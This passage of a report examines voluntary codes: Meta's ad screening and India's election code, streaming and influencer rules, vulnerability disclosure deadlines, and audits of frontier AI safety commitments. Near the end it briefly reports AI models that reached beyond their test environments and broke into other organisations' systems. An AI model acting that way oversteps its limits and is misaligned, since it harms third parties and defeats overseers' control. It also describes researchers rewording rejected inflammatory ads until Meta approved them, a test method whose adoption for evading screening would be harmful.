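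*Meta fails to stop violent and inflammatory AI-generated ads targeting Indian voters* (Ekō, 2024) describes another test, of how Meta screened adverts before publication. The campaign group Ekō and its partner India Civil Watch International submitted 22 inflammatory adverts in five languages between 8 and 13 May. Each had an AI-generated image, and some called for violence against Muslims. The two groups scheduled the adverts for districts entering the silence period and withdrew them before anyone could see them.

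Meta approved 14 of the 22 adverts within a day. It rejected five for hate speech or incitement, and three because they might be political adverts from accounts that had not proved their identity. When the researchers changed a few words or the image in a rejected advert, the revised version could get approval in less than 12 hours.

Ekō said the approvals broke Meta's own rules on hate speech, but they may not have broken the code. Meta replied that it removed "any potentially violating ads escalated to us by the Commission during silence periods" and that the Commission had a priority channel for reporting content. The code requires this. The companies never promised to find illegal adverts themselves, so Meta could approve an advert calling for violence on the eve of a vote without breaking the code.

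The Commission has not always described the platforms' promise on political adverts accurately. Its training slides say platforms "will ensure" that all political adverts have official certificates. Under the code, platforms agree only to let advertisers submit certificates and to act on uncertified adverts that the Commission reports. An official who relied on the slides might assume that platforms were already checking adverts for certificates.

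The code also does not cover many political adverts. *Dispatches on Tech and Democracy* (Sinha, 2024) notes that neither the Commission nor election law defines political advertising, so each platform uses its own definition. Supporters can buy adverts for a party without a formal link to it, and the penalty for spending on a candidate's behalf without written permission is only 500 rupees. Mishra (2024) found pages labelled "digital creator" that were buying adverts on Meta to support parties during the campaign.

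### Orders that the public could not read

The Commission published less detail in 2024. *Commission's second Suo motu report on two month's enforcement of MCC* (2024) says that officials had acted on 99.9% of 422,432 complaints from citizens, but these covered every kind of campaign violation, including illegal hoardings. The report mentions a few social media posts but gives no count of removals by platform.

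Requests for more information produced little. ThePrint's *ECI refuses to disclose correspondence with social media companies after their objection* reports that in 2022 the Commission refused to release three years of correspondence with social media companies. According to Inc42's *Social Media Companies Deny Sharing EC-Related Information Through RTI Queries*, Facebook and Google had declined to consent, and Twitter, ShareChat and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had not replied. The Commission had earlier refused one applicant a copy of the committee's 2019 report because the companies objected, although another applicant obtained it. Although the code is supposed to bring transparency to elections, its signatories have therefore had some say over what the public can learn about it.

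*Ashlesh Biradar vs Election Commission Of India* (Samariya, 2025), a decision rejecting an appeal over a later information request, records that the Commission sent X 23 takedown orders between January 2023 and 19 April 2024. Twelve concerned a group of five state elections, and five concerned the general election that was just starting. The Commission would not release copies of the orders. It said it sent them only to platforms, not to the people whose posts it wanted removed. When asked whether those people received a hearing or could appeal, it answered that "no such information is available".

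X made some of the orders public in April 2024. The company had hidden posts by politicians from several parties, including the BJP. It notified the affected users, said it disagreed with the orders and called on the Commission to publish all future ones. The Wire reports that the Commission had reminded X by email that the company had signed the voluntary code, which required quick action on legal requests.

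That email supports the critics' argument that the state steers supposedly voluntary codes. The Quint notes that platforms may have no legal duty to obey an order based on the Model Code of Conduct, which is not itself a law. If so, the voluntary code let the Commission remove political speech that it might not have been able to remove under the law alone. The code's text offers some protection, since it refers throughout to "valid" or "lawful" requests. Facebook apparently tried to use that protection in 2019, when an executive answered a request to remove a BJP politician's adverts by asking which law they broke. That was a reasonable question under this code, though SabrangIndia calls the response "stunning".

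Other critics think the Commission asks too little of the platforms. The Association for Democratic Reforms' *Civil society raises concerns regarding electoral integrity* complains that nobody monitors whether platforms comply and that voters have no remedy if they don't. These criticisms are compatible, because a takedown channel can be too weak against illegal adverts from a well-funded party and too strong against an individual politician's post. Publishing the orders would help with both, since outsiders could check which posts the Commission had chosen and how long each platform took to comply.

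The government has recently moved a little in this direction. Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported on 2 December that a ministry advisory called on platforms to share government takedown notices, including the alleged violation, with affected users. The advisory does not cover blocking orders under Section 69A of the Information Technology Act. The news came after the digital-rights group SFLC.in published new criticism of removals in *Silencing Digital Dissent* (2026), its account of a crackdown on posts during protests against the Chief Election Commissioner.

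### A streaming code that the government took over

For several years the Indian government saw no need to regulate video streaming. In 2018 it told the Delhi High Court that streaming services needed no licence because viewers choose what to watch, and the court dismissed a petition for new rules. Complaints about obscenity and national security increased as the services grew, and the industry began writing codes. Amazon did not sign the first two codes, in January 2019 and February 2020, but it signed the third in September 2020.

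*Leading OTT players agree to universal self-regulation code* lists 15 signatories to that third code, including Netflix, Amazon Prime Video and Disney+ Hotstar. They agreed to give programmes age ratings and content descriptions, offer parental controls and set up a complaints process. Each company would have an advisory panel to hear appeals, with at least three members, including two of its own senior executives and one independent adviser, so the executives could outvote the adviser on a panel of three.

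If the code was meant to prevent regulation, it failed within a year. The Information Technology Rules of 2021 applied a government code of ethics to streaming services, much to the surprise of experts, since the draft rules of 2018 had not mentioned such services. The new system kept age ratings and company complaint departments but added two levels above them:

1. The streaming service must acknowledge a complaint within 24 hours and resolve it within 15 days.
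2. An industry body hears appeals. It has up to six members, and a retired senior judge or other eminent expert leads it. The Ministry of Information and Broadcasting must approve the body.
3. A committee made up mostly of central government officials oversees the system and can hear further appeals.

This is co-regulation in which the government has more power than the industry body. *IT Rules, 2021* (Shreya, Rizvi and colleagues, 2023) explains that the industry body cannot enforce its own decisions. It must refer a case to the government committee if a service ignores its order, or if it thinks a programme should be cut or changed. A dissatisfied viewer can appeal to the next level, but a streaming service has to go to court.

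Shreya and colleagues interviewed 33 people for this part of their study, including streaming companies, lawyers and film-makers. Two-thirds of the companies said the rules had caused no significant business problems. All had joined one of the two approved industry bodies for streaming, and most had no trouble meeting the deadlines. The lawyers and academics were more worried, chiefly about the government's control over the second and third levels and vague definitions of forbidden content. They still credited the rules with making the companies more accountable to users.

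The companies' satisfaction is weak evidence that complaints are handled well. IAMAI co-produced the study, and one of the study's editors directed IAMAI's complaints body for streaming. The study mainly interviewed people from the industry and experts, though people who have complained are best placed to judge the system. It also recommends making users more aware of the process. When few viewers know they can complain, a low number of complaints is little evidence that services follow the rules.

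Why the companies joined is less clear. Two high courts had suspended the parts of the rules that required services to follow the code of ethics and use the three levels, but the companies interviewed took part anyway. They may have found the system useful, expected the courts to restore the rules eventually, or feared something stricter. According to AVIA's *Market Summary*, a record kept by a video industry association, the telecoms regulator argued in an April 2022 consultation paper on media ownership that self-regulation in the media was not enough without some power of enforcement.

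### Influencers and the adverts nobody can see

Since 2021, the Advertising Standards Council of India has required influencers to label posts they make in return for money or other benefits. It has also written rules for particular products, including guidelines on adverts for cryptocurrencies and similar assets, which AVIA dates to early 2022. The council can ask an influencer to change or withdraw a post, but it cannot impose a fine.

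Consumer law gives the advertising council's rules more force than the election code has. Under the Consumer Protection Act of 2019, a government authority can fine an advertiser or endorser up to 1 million rupees for a misleading advert, and up to 5 million for a repeat offence. It can also temporarily ban someone from endorsing products. Under government guidance issued in 2023, influencers should disclose their commercial ties, so an influencer who ignores the council may also face action by a public authority. This resembles American privacy codes backed by the FTC, except that the duty to disclose applies whether or not the influencer has signed a code.

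Complaint outcomes are a poor measure of how many influencers comply. If the council examines 1,000 posts and finds that 950 needed a label, the 95% reflects how well the council or the complainants chose the posts. The true rate of unlabelled adverts could be far lower. Checking every recent post by a random sample of influencers would give a better estimate of that rate, but probably one that is too low, because readers often cannot tell an unlabelled advert from a sincere recommendation without seeing the contract or the payment. Any count will therefore tend to miss the most carefully hidden adverts.

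## Software vulnerability disclosure before and after legal duties

Someone who finds a security flaw in a company's software can publish it, whereas someone who complains about an unlabelled advert has to wait for a regulator or trade body to act. The threat of publication has pushed large software companies to fix flaws within months without any law requiring it. Makers of consumer devices were much slower to publish instructions for reporting flaws when governments merely asked them to.

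The usual practice is coordinated disclosure, which Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026) describe in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT*. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company, which normally acknowledges the report within a day or two. The company then investigates and releases a fix, often within 30 to 90 days. Afterward, the finder, the company or both publish the details. A vulnerability disclosure policy is a company's published instructions for this process. It states where to send a report, and a good one also states how soon the company will respond and includes a promise not to sue people who follow the rules.

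### What a deadline adds

If a software vendor never fixes a flaw, the person who found it must either keep quiet or publish anyway. Google's security researchers let vendors set the publication date for more than a decade, because they reasoned that publishing a flaw before there is a fix helps attackers. According to Project Zero (2019), many fixes took over six months and some flaws were never fixed.

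Google set up the Project Zero team in 2014 to look for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. The team gave every company 90 days to release a fix, with 14 more if one was nearly ready, and then published the details whether or not the company agreed. By July 2025 it had reported 2,131 flaws under this rule, and companies had fixed 95.5% of them in time. It published details of the other 95 before a fix was available. About one flaw in eight has needed the 14-day extension since it was introduced in February 2015.

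Project Zero rarely makes exceptions. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* lists five in 12 years, including one for Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that the team kept private for 216 days.

Fixes also became faster. Schoen (2022), a member of the team, reported that companies took an average of 67 days to fix flaws reported in 2019 and 52 days to fix those reported in 2021. The second average is based on only 63 flaws, and the researchers may have looked at different products. Over the three years, Linux developers took 25 days on average, Google 44, Apple 69 and Microsoft 83. Microsoft fixed 15 of its 80 flaws in the extra two weeks and only four later, which suggests that its developers were working to the deadline, although Schoen also blames its monthly update schedule.

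Schoen warns that companies may treat Project Zero's reports as a special case because they know the team will publish. That makes the figures a poor guide to how fast companies fix flaws in general, but it supports the idea that the threat of publication works. Project Zero acknowledges that some companies have put its reports ahead of others that came without a deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying other repairs.

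Arora, Krishnan and colleagues made the best-known attempt to measure the effect of publication itself in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006). They combined records from CERT/CC, a centre that passes reports of flaws to companies, and SecurityFocus, a website that published them. They estimated that disclosure made a company 137% more likely to release a fix, and that immediate publication brought the fix forward by almost 29 days. A journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, appeared in 2010.

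When the blog Shape of Code (2016) plotted how long flaws from 2001 to 2003 stayed unfixed, the raw curves seemed to contradict the belief that publicity speeds up repairs. The curves and the belief could both be right, because nobody assigned flaws to publication at random. Arora and colleagues found that companies fix severe flaws faster, so if finders tend to report the worst flaws privately, those flaws will get quick fixes because they are severe. A fair estimate of the effect of publicity has to allow for severity.

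Immediate publication also leaves users exposed until the fix arrives, and a deadline is a compromise. Project Zero argued in 2025 that publishing a few unfixed flaws gave attackers little help, because an attack usually needs several flaws, the team publishes only one part, and a fix tends to follow soon after a missed deadline. This argument depends on attackers needing time and skill to turn a published flaw into a working attack.

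Unlike most industry codes, this arrangement gives the company no veto over the penalty. Ukie had no power over the games companies that broke its loot-box principles, and TRUSTe would have lost a fee by expelling a customer. A finder can damage a company's reputation by telling the truth about a flaw, without having any authority over the company. Finders fit King and Lenox's description of "informed outsiders" well, except that they must first find the flaw.

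### Device makers under a code and then a law

Many makers of connected devices, such as doorbells and baby monitors, gave people who found vulnerabilities no way to contact them. In October 2018 the UK government asked these companies, in a voluntary code of practice, to have a vulnerability disclosure policy. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP) Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Neve and Rogers, 2024) reports that on 29 April 2024 the UK became the first country to make this a legal duty for consumer devices.

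The consultancy Copper Horse has checked makers' websites every year since 2018 for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body. It builds its list from the best-selling products at retailers around the world. From 2020 it has also recorded whether the policy gives any timelines for responding, as the UK law requires. These are the results, with the timeline figures for the last three years:

| Year | Makers checked | Had a policy | Had a policy with timelines |
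|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | – | 9.7% | – |
| 2019 | – | 13.3% | – |
| 2020 | – | 18.9% | – |
| 2021 | – | 21.6% | – |
| 2022 | 332 | 27.1% | – |
| 2023 | 446 | 24.0% | 9.4% |
| 2024 | 458 | 35.6% | 21.2% |
| 2025 | 491 | 40.5% | 27.7% |

The share fell in 2023 because Copper Horse added many new companies to its sample, most of which had no policy. The number of makers with a policy rose from 90 to 107. (Copper Horse also overlooked Dyson's policy that year.) The jump in 2024 therefore overstates the improvement. Measured from 2022, the share rose by about 4 percentage points a year, the same pace as under the voluntary code, and it rose by 5 points in 2025. These figures alone could suggest that the law made no difference.

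The content of makers' disclosure policies suggests that the UK law led more of them to publish one. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of makers whose policy gave timelines, as the law requires, rose from 42 to 136, while the number whose policy gave none fell from 65 to 63. Some of the new policies mention the law by name, and Copper Horse found others in the legal sections of company websites, where security researchers are unlikely to look.

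The changing sample cannot explain the latest rise either. Among the 423 makers listed in both 2024 and 2025, 24 gained a policy and five lost one, a net gain of 4.5 percentage points. The 68 makers added in 2025 lowered the overall share, since only 16 of them had a policy.

Other laws are a more serious rival explanation. The EU adopted its Cyber Resilience Act in October 2024, and from December 2027 companies that sell connected products there must have a disclosure policy. Those that don't may be fined or have their products removed from the market. Australia's rules apply to devices made from March 2026. A company that sells worldwide needs only one policy for all these countries, so it has little reason to wait for the later deadlines. The British law probably explains the timing of many policies, but some of those companies would have needed one within three years anyway.

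Companies can also adopt disclosure policies without a consumer law. Copper Horse tracks a separate group of 48 firms that make connected devices for businesses, and 44 of them (92%) have a disclosure policy. Business customers may ask about security before they buy, which few consumers do. The group is small and has not changed recently, so the comparison is only rough, but it suggests that the voluntary approach failed with consumer devices partly because customers put so little pressure on manufacturers.

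### Policies behind the products on sale

The UK law also makes retailers responsible for what they stock. Copper Horse tests this by listing the makers of the most popular connected products at several large shops and checking each maker for a policy. The totals count a maker again for every shop that sells its products:

| Shops in | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 23 of 41 (56%) | 55 of 75 (73%) | 70 of 81 (86%) |
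| Other European countries | 38 of 67 (57%) | 43 of 70 (61%) | 58 of 75 (77%) |
| US | 22 of 58 (38%) | 29 of 64 (45%) | 35 of 45 (78%) |

(The report's text swaps the European and American totals for 2025. The figures here follow its shop-by-shop results.)

All 15 makers sampled at three British chains, Currys, John Lewis and Argos, had a vulnerability disclosure policy in 2025. Moor (2026), who runs the IoT Security Foundation, calls the retail results "the direct impact" of the UK law. The British figures give this some support, since British and other European shops were level in 2023 and the British ones were 12 points ahead a few months after the law took effect.

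The American figures rose most in 2025, even though the US has no such law. Part of that rise is artificial, because Copper Horse looked at no more than 15 makers per shop in 2025, after including 29 at Walmart and 23 at Best Buy a year earlier, and so left out more of the obscure brands. It looked at 15 makers each at Currys, John Lewis and Argos in both years, which makes their improvement more reliable. American shoppers may also benefit from the British law, since a policy that a company writes for the UK is on the same website for everyone.

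These shops sell many devices, so users are probably better off than the 40.5% suggests. The worst cases are in online marketplaces. Amazon's British site had the lowest score of any shop in 2025, with nine makers out of 15. A law on disclosure policies can also do little about manufacturers that nobody can identify. Walmart's site offered one device whose supposed maker sold trousers, and a vehicle tracker with no brand.

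Having a policy also doesn't guarantee that a company will deal with reports. HackerOne, which handles reports for other companies, publishes how often its clients respond within its recommended times. The exercise-bike maker Peloton did so for 11% of reports, and Weber, a barbecue maker that seems to have written its policy because of the UK law, did so for 33%. Tefal printed a link to its policy in its product manuals, but by 2025 the link no longer worked. Six of the 199 makers with policies forbid finders to publish, which removes the threat that makes Project Zero's reports hard to ignore.

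### A pledge that anyone could sign

The United States tried another voluntary approach, this time for business software. In May 2024 its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched a pledge with seven goals for companies to work towards within a year of signing:

- get more customers to use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password
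- reduce the use of default passwords
- make whole classes of flaw rarer
- help customers install fixes
- publish a vulnerability disclosure policy
- publish accurate and timely records of flaws
- give customers the means to detect intrusions

Most of the goals in CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* are loose. The pledge commits companies to "a good-faith effort", lets them decide how to show progress and states that CISA neither enforces it nor verifies what they do. A company that makes no progress towards a goal is only "encouraged" to explain why. The goal on disclosure policies is much more exact. A company's policy must let members of the public test its products, promise not to take legal action against those who do so in good faith, give them a clear way to report flaws and allow the flaws to be made public. Anyone could check whether a signatory had such a policy by reading its website.

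The industry was partly responsible for the pledge's loose terms. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA first wanted firmer commitments and that executives pushed back. As with recycled packaging in Malhotra and colleagues' experiment, an easy promise attracted many signatures. The pledge had 68 signatories at launch, and CISA's list, *Secure by Design Pledge Signers*, later grew to 267.

Far fewer companies published anything about their progress. About six months in, Jack Cable, who helped run the programme, counted "maybe 15 or so" concrete reports in an interview with The Record, *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*. He was pleased with their detail and mentioned Microsoft's wider use of multi-factor authentication and Fortinet's automatic security updates. These changes were useful, though the reports cannot show whether the companies would have made them without the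 pledge.

Cable said CISA would not remove companies that fell behind, because customers should be able to see which ones had signed and then failed to deliver. A planned web page would link to every company's reports, making any gap obvious. He also wanted an independent civil-society group to judge progress, because CISA didn't want to both organise the effort and assess it.

The plan not to expel companies was reasonable, because expulsion would have hidden their failures and done little harm to an unknown company. But it needed a complete list of progress reports and someone to point out which companies were missing. In June 2025, a month after the first 68 companies reached their deadline, CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* listed only ten companies, including Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare, Microsoft and Snowflake. Cable had counted more the previous autumn, so the page was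 probably incomplete, and customers could not tell whether a missing company had done nothing or CISA had missed its report.

By then the programme's three leaders had left. Cable departed at the end of the Biden administration, and Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek took the Trump administration's offer of paid resignation in 2025. In March of that year the software trade body BSA had asked the White House to end "quasi-regulatory actions in cybersecurity", though it did not name the pledge. One person familiar with the programme told Cybersecurity Dive that companies would resist if CISA tried to promote it again.

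The pledge's list of signatories nevertheless grew. *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), a blog post by the security company Bright Defense, put it at 367 organisations in June. The theory of regulatory threat would not predict this growth, since government pressure had eased. Sales are a likelier motive, and Bright Defense recommends the list to software buyers vetting suppliers. If buyers treat a signature as a good sign without asking for a progress report, the pledge has the same weakness as TRUSTe's seal.

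CISA again asked software makers to remove recurring weaknesses at the source, in a review described by Zorz (2026) in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*. Lord and Zabierek are continuing their work outside government and launched their own software safety organisation in November, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*.

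An older alliance of technology companies, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, also wants its members to publish disclosure policies. Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Adopt a coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* reports that more than 100 signatories have done so. It doesn't give the total number of signatories, so readers can't calculate a compliance rate, and it doesn't separate companies that wrote a policy because of the accord from those that already had one. The alliance could make the compliance rate clear by publishing a full list of members with a link to each member's policy, if it has one.

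### Shorter deadlines for AI-found flaws

In 2026 AI models became good enough at finding flaws to disrupt the timetable that coordinated disclosure depends on. Silvanovich (2026) reports in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Attackers can use the same tools, so someone else is more likely to find a privately reported flaw before the fix is released. Attackers can also use AI to work out a flaw from its fix almost at once, which puts users who have not yet installed the update at risk.

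On 13 November Project Zero simplified its rule. It will now publish every flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it, regardless of whether or when the company fixes it. The limit is 90 days for now and will fall to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Project Zero also dropped the 14-day extension and the extra month users had to install a fix before the details came out. Silvanovich explains that arguing with companies over whether each flaw counted as fixed had become unmanageable at the new volume.

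Three days later the AI company Anthropic, whose models also find flaws in other people's software, shortened its own deadline. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts it from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027. Anthropic gives companies less time for the flaws that could do the most harm, whereas Project Zero ignores severity because it doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw.

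Companies will have to work much faster to meet a 30-day limit. Schoen's average for 2021 was 52 days, and his figures for web browsers show where the time went:

| Browser software | Days to write the fix | Days from fix to release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 5.3 | 24.6 | 29.9 |
| Firefox | 16.6 | 21.1 | 37.8 |
| WebKit (used by Apple's Safari) | 11.6 | 61.1 | 72.7 |

Anthropic points out that AI can now help write fixes, but for all three browsers most of the delay came later, between when the fix appeared in the public source code and when it was released to users. For WebKit this took two months, during which an attacker could have read the fix and worked out the flaw. Companies that want to meet the new limits will therefore have to change how they test and release updates.

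Before Project Zero settled on the new schedule, the companies that receive most of its reports objected that cutting the deadline immediately would expose users while companies were still improving their systems. They also warned that developers might fix flaws with a deadline before more dangerous ones without one, and that a company that could not meet the limit might stop trying. Project Zero phased in the change because of these concerns. The last concern is valid for any deadline, since the threat of publication has no effect on a company that expects to miss the date whatever it does.

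The burden will be heaviest for open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic says it will suggest a fix where it can and agree on a manageable pace before it sends a project many reports. It will also allow more time for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure. In July the White House launched a clearinghouse for sharing and fixing flaws discovered by AI (Hale 2026, *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*).

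Finders are struggling to keep to their deadlines too. Anthropic disclosed that it had not published some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier, although its own policy said it would. It has now given the maintainers another 30 days. The delay may well have protected people who use the affected software, but a company that misses one deadline without consequence has less reason to hurry before the next.

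## Frontier AI commitments scored against public evidence

The companies that build the most capable AI models have signed three sets of safety promises with governments since 2023. Researchers scored 16 companies against the first set, using what the companies had published about their own work, and the average was just over 50%. The score reflects how well the companies documented their work more than how safe their models were. Some of the best evidence on later promises comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic in 2026 and suggested that Anthropic's August risk report could have been more informative about the speed-up in the company's research.

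### Promises made in 2023, 2024 and 2026

The Biden White House announced the first commitments in July 2023 with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple joined in July 2024. There were eight commitments:

1. Test models by trying to make them do harmful things, known as red-teaming, with help from outsiders.
2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments.
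3. Protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, against theft.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated sound and images.
6. Publish reports on what models can do, their limits and their safety tests.
7. Research the risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Use AI to work on major problems such as climate change and cancer.

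The three-page text did not specify how much of this would be enough. It also applied only to future models. The July version covered models more powerful than any then available, and the September version covered those more powerful than the signatory's own best. Read literally, it required very little of a company that never built a stronger model.

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Nine of them had also signed the White House commitments. The other seven included Elon Musk's xAI, Mistral in France, Samsung and Naver in South Korea and Zhipu in China, so the Seoul commitments covered much more of the world. They aim to improve risk management, accountability and transparency. Each company's main promise is to write a safety framework that explains how it will assess its models' risks and sets thresholds at which it will act to reduce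 them.

The third set is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed both earlier sets, did not sign this one.

The accord followed several incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had reached beyond their test environments. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks companies for four layers of control:

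- Internal controls should monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and should keep them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team should check that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor should assess the controls too.
- An independent committee of the board should oversee all of this and receive the auditor's reports.

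Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duties. It mentions that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the companies with "accepting responsibility" for safety.

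The accord itself gave no deadlines. On 3 December the White House announced these, as listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| What each company should do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own model safety team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
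| Adopt minimum standards for its controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check that it is following the accord | 31 January 2027 |

These deadlines make the accord easier to check than most of the 2023 commitments, because a company either will or won't have an auditor in January. Judging whether the auditor has achieved anything will be much harder. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They may also start work before there is a standard to audit against, since each company's internal minimum standards are due a month later. The promise on board review is weaker still, because companies only "will aim" to have the committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

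### Thirty questions for 16 companies

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check of the 2023 commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. On model weight security, for example, they asked whether a company had cybersecurity practices for its weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights.

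The researchers looked for answers in documents that the companies had released by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and news reports. A company got a point if its documents showed that it had done what the question described, and nothing otherwise. Two of the researchers answered all 480 questions separately and agreed on 363 (76%). The whole team settled the rest.

The published paper gives these scores:

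| Company | Score | Signed | Member of the Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Google | 77% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% each | July 2023 | Yes |
| IBM | 53% | September 2023 | No |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% each | September 2023 | No |
| Cohere | 43% | September 2023 | No |
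| Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% each | September 2023 | No |
| Inflection | 37% | July 2023 | No |
| Apple | 13% | July 2024 | No |

Small differences in this table mean little. OpenAI scored one question higher than Anthropic, and the researchers initially disagreed on about one answer in four.

The large gap between the top six companies and the rest is harder to dismiss. All six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, a trade body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The forum may have helped, since it publishes technical reports partly meant to make voluntary commitments easier to follow. A little of the gap comes from the scoring. On one question, Wang and colleagues gave companies a point for belonging to a group that shares information on risks, based largely on forum membership.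 But that question is worth only 3.3 percentage points, and the gap is about 34.

The members also differed from the other companies in ways unrelated to the forum. Several of the others mainly use or support AI models rather than develop them, so a promise to guard model weights hardly applied to them. Comparing members with outsiders therefore can't show what membership changed, as was also true of the chemical industry's programme.

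The companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher, averaging 69% compared with 45% for those that signed two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring ended, so the extra two months probably explain little of the difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the first group's business. If so, some of the highest-scoring companies may have had the least to change. Apple had only five months before the scoring ended, which may partly excuse its low score.

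### Which promises companies documented

Companies scored worst on the commitment to secure model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got two points out of three. Anthropic was the only company to mention a programme against insider threats, while OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments and access controls.

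The second-lowest average, 34%, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight companies scored zero. This is more surprising, because a company may have a good reason to keep a security programme secret, but a reward scheme works only if people know about it. Some companies did have schemes that failed the test. Salesforce, for example, pointed to its existing rewards for reporting flaws, but its documents didn't specify that the rewards covered its AI systems.

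On several other questions, few or no companies got the point. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, which they earned by agreeing to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams enough authority or resources. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI.

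By contrast, all 16 companies published information on what their models could do. Wang and colleagues note that the market clearly rewards this. Companies would have advertised their models' abilities without a request from the White House, so the commitment probably had little to do with the disclosure.

The highest average, 92%, was for watermarks and similar measures, but it is inflated because many companies got full credit for having no audio or image models, and so nothing to mark. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. The questions on marking were worth four of the 30 points, or 13% of the total, so a company without such models could score as much on these questions alone as Apple did overall.

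### Why the average appears as 52%, 53% and 54%

The study's reported average differs between versions. It is 52% on the conference's web page, 53% in the summary of the revised preprint, and 54% in the summary of the published paper. The results sections give 52.3% in the earlier preprint and 53.3% in the published paper.

The one-point difference is about five of the 480 answers, so the revision changed a net five from "no" to "yes". The net change came from the September 2023 signatories, whose average rose from 42.5% to 44.6%, or five more of their 240 answers. The July 2023 group stayed at 69.0% and Apple at 13.3%. The 54% figure doesn't match the published paper's own results and is probably a mistake, so 53% is the best figure to quote.

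The figure for model weights has a similar problem. The summaries of the preprint and the published paper give 17%, but the published results give 22.9%. The higher figure can't be right if 11 companies scored zero, because the other five got at most two points out of three, which would make the average no higher than 21%. The researchers probably credited a few more companies during the revision and forgot to update the count of zeros. On either figure, most companies had published very little about how they protect their weights.

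### What the scores leave out

A company that published nothing would score zero, even if it kept every other promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. The researchers acknowledge that some companies may have kept promises without leaving public evidence, and that full openness about how model weights are secured could make them less secure. They reply that each of the three questions on weights was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much risk.

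The scores can also be too generous, since each company controls the documents that decide its score. Where the wording was vague, the researchers gave a point for reasonable steps even if the company also did something that undermined them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse.

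Some companies judged their own compliance even more leniently. Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but any company that reports publicly could claim the same. Anthropic more usefully published a page listing each of its commitments next to the actions it had taken. The page gives outsiders something specific to check, but like the platforms' reports under the EU disinformation code, it doesn't prove that those actions were enough.

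The scores describe companies at a single date, so they can't show whether the commitments changed anything. A company that was already red-teaming its models in early 2023 would get the same points as one that started because of its promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after signing a commitment, partly to make clear what they did differently because of it. Readers would also need a report on the six months before signing for comparison.

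A high score does not guarantee safe behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic, which came first and second, were among the companies whose models later reached beyond their test environments. This doesn't show that the commitments failed, because those companies build some of the most capable models and chose to disclose the incidents. But one of the five points OpenAI missed, for giving trust and safety teams enough authority or resources, looks more important in hindsight. According to Basu, the New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models started breaking into other organisations' systems.

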